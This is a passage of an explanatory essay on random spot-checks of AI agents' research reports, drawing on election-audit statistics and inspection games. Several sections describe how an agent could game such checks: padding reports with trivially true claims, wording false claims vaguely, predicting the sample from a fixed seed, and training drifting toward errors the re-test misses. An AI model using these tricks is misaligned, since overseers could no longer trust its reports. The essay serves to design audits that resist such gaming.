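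A reader can combine the two approaches by demanding more certainty. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) proves that in two-candidate contests every prior has a maximum risk, so auditors can choose a threshold that keeps this risk below any limit. In the example, the confident reader would have to demand about 99.4% certainty instead of 95% to keep the risk at 5%.

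A reader who rejects priors can still say that if the report had 15 or more false claims, it would have passed at most 4.7% of the time, but they can't turn this into a probability that the report is good. If the checker publishes the sample size and the verdicts, each reader can choose which prior to apply, if any.

### Passing more often without being more accurate

A writer can raise the pass rate by adding claims that are certain to be true. Jiang and colleagues raised a factuality score this way with biographies that stated obvious facts, and the same trick works when only a sample of claims is checked. If the example report has 15 false claims and its agent adds easy claims such as "switching off H changes the activity of later layers", the pass rate tends to rise even though all 15 false claims remain.

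| Easy claims added | Claims on the list | Error rate | Chance that 54 re-tests are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 5% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 600 | 2.5% | 24% |
| 1,200 | 1,500 | 1% | 58% |

A list of 1,500 claims requires 58 re-tests instead of 54, which lowers the chance of passing only to 55%. The bound on the error rate remains valid because the error rate has fallen. But the report still contains all 15 false claims and the conclusions that depend on them.

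Vague wording has a similar effect, because a claim such as "H contributes to the answer" is hard to refute. If the agent rewrites ten of its 15 false claims so vaguely that they pass any re-test, only five can still fail, and the report passes the 54-claim check 37% of the time instead of 4.7%.

Weighting claims by importance removes most of the benefit of padding. If the checker re-tests all ten headline claims, adding easy claims doesn't keep any of them from being tested. If each of the 1,200 easy claims gets a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary light claim, together they weigh as much as 12 ordinary light claims. The earlier rule of counting untestable claims as false works well against vague wording, as does setting a minimum effect size for words such as "contributes".

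If developers train an agent on whether its reports pass the check, and padded reports pass more often, the agent will tend to write padded reports, even if it doesn't intend to.

### Fixing the report before the draw

If an author knows which claims the checker will draw, the author can put false claims elsewhere, and a larger sample won't help much. A checker who draws the sample with software could make it predictable by accident. Programs usually generate random samples from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence. If the checker always uses the seed 42, as many programmers do, an agent that knows the length of the list can calculate which 54 positions will come up.

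Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, recommend that election officials commit irrevocably to the results and number everything they might audit before anyone generates the seed. Otherwise a cheat could change the results in places that the audit will miss. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) warns that someone who knew the seed before officials fixed the order of the ballots could arrange for the sample to support a dishonest result. With these precautions, the guarantee doesn't require an honest author. *MERGE* (2024) defines it for an adversary who may distribute the wrong records in any way but must commit to them before the random draw.

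For a mechanism report, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Save the report, its code, the numbered claim list, the weights and the verdict rule. Publish a cryptographic hash of the files, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters them.
2. Publish the program that will turn a seed into a sample. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) recommends this so that observers can rerun the selection themselves.
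3. Generate the seed in a way that the author can't predict.
4. Draw the sample once, and publish the seed with the verdicts.

Dice are enough for the third step. For Colorado's 2025 election audit, officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting and entered the digits into open-source software, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). Calandrino and colleagues suggest a method for people who don't trust each other. Each participant rolls dice in private and seals the numbers in an envelope. A computer later combines all the numbers into one seed, which is unpredictable as long as at least one participant is honest.

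The fourth step follows *SOBA* (2011), which tells election officials to choose the seed only once. Redrawing the seed would give a bad report extra chances to pass, just as resubmitting it does.

### What random checks do to a writer who expects them

So far we have assumed that the errors were already in the report when the checker drew the sample. But a writer who expects a check may take more care. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who might gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s.

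The simplest model treats the chance of detection as fixed. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that the inspected party does better by obeying the rule if

chance of detection × penalty > chance of escape × gain.

Suppose an agent saves effort by inventing a result, and the resulting claim is false. Under the 54-claim plan, the checker has an 18% chance of sampling that claim, and a re-test has a sensitivity of 70%, so the overall chance of detection is 12.6%. To deter the agent, the penalty must be about seven times the gain. If the agent's guesses are right four times out of five, the chance of detection falls to 2.5%, and the penalty must be 39 times the gain. Sampling the agent's log would catch invented results more reliably, because the log would contain no experiment even when the guess was correct.

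False alarms weaken deterrence because honest writers also risk the penalty. If the re-test catches 30% of the false claims it checks, the penalty must be about 18 times the gain from a false claim to deter writers from making one. If the re-test also flags 20% of true claims, and every flag brings the same penalty, the penalty must be 53 times the gain.

More frequent checks can change what a writer does. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) describes an applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of their assets at a cost of 0.2, plus another 2 if caught. With a 5% chance of detection, faking has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40% the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. But if honest work costs too much, stricter checks make the applicant give up. An agent in that position might drop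 its hardest claims, which would lower the error rate but make the report less informative.

The result changes if the inspector also responds to incentives. As Spengler recounts, the economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that crime depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty, and George Tsebelis later replied that this does not hold when police and criminals react to each other. A larger penalty discourages crime, so the police inspect less, until crime is as attractive as before. In the standard game, the rate of violations therefore depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) reaches this conclusion.

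Later work disputes how far this result extends. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game using empirical findings and concluded that severity may affect offending. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) simulated limited numbers of people and found that the risk of widespread crime was highest with moderate penalties and lower with light ones.

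In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on public transport, the company keeps the fines, so its incentives also affect how often it checks and how often passengers cheat. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, his formulas give a check rate of 5% and a cheating rate of 2.5%. Doubling the fine halves both rates. Checks that look random to the inspector don't deter people who can anticipate them. Avenhaus notes that in Munich the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, partly because regular fare-dodgers recognised them.

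An inspector can avoid the problem of slackening by committing to a rate of random checks and keeping to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that if the inspector does this with a verifiable randomizing device, the same inspection rate as before makes the other side obey the rule for as long as inspections remain. Suppose a checker has one inspection for two reports, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating. The best plan is to inspect the first report with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the inspection for the second. The writer is then honest in the first report and cheats in the second only if the checker has already used the inspection. A checker who inspects each report independently with a fixed probability never runs out of inspections, but must inspect slightly more than half of the reports on average to deter cheating.

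These models assume a penalty that the writer cares about, and it isn't obvious what that means for an AI agent. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that an agent has an incentive only when training makes a behaviour more likely. By that definition, rejecting a report gives an agent no incentive if its developers never use the verdict in training. Rejection may still influence the developers, if it loses them money or damages their reputation.

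They also trained two copies of a small coding model, one to write programs or abstain, and the other to write tests that would expose bugs. In the basic version of their game, the honest share depends only on the auditor's payoffs:

honest share = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

If these are 10, 1 and 2, the honest share at equilibrium is 75%, whatever the penalty for the writer. Since training may not settle at that equilibrium, they adjusted the rewards during training. The share of samples that were wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%, whereas it stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. This was a single training run, and part of the improvement came from the model abstaining. On a separate set of 400 tasks, the adjusted model made fewer wrong attempts than a version with a simple fixed reward, but it also solved fewer tasks.

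If the re-test can't detect a certain kind of error, such as a mislabelled feature that passes on the usual prompts, training on spot-check results won't penalise the agent for it and may make such errors more common. The pass rate would then rise without any gain in accuracy. A checker can look for this by varying the re-tests and planting new kinds of errors. Penalties also don't reduce mistakes that the agent couldn't have avoided with more care, so the checker still needs the random sample to estimate how many of those remain.
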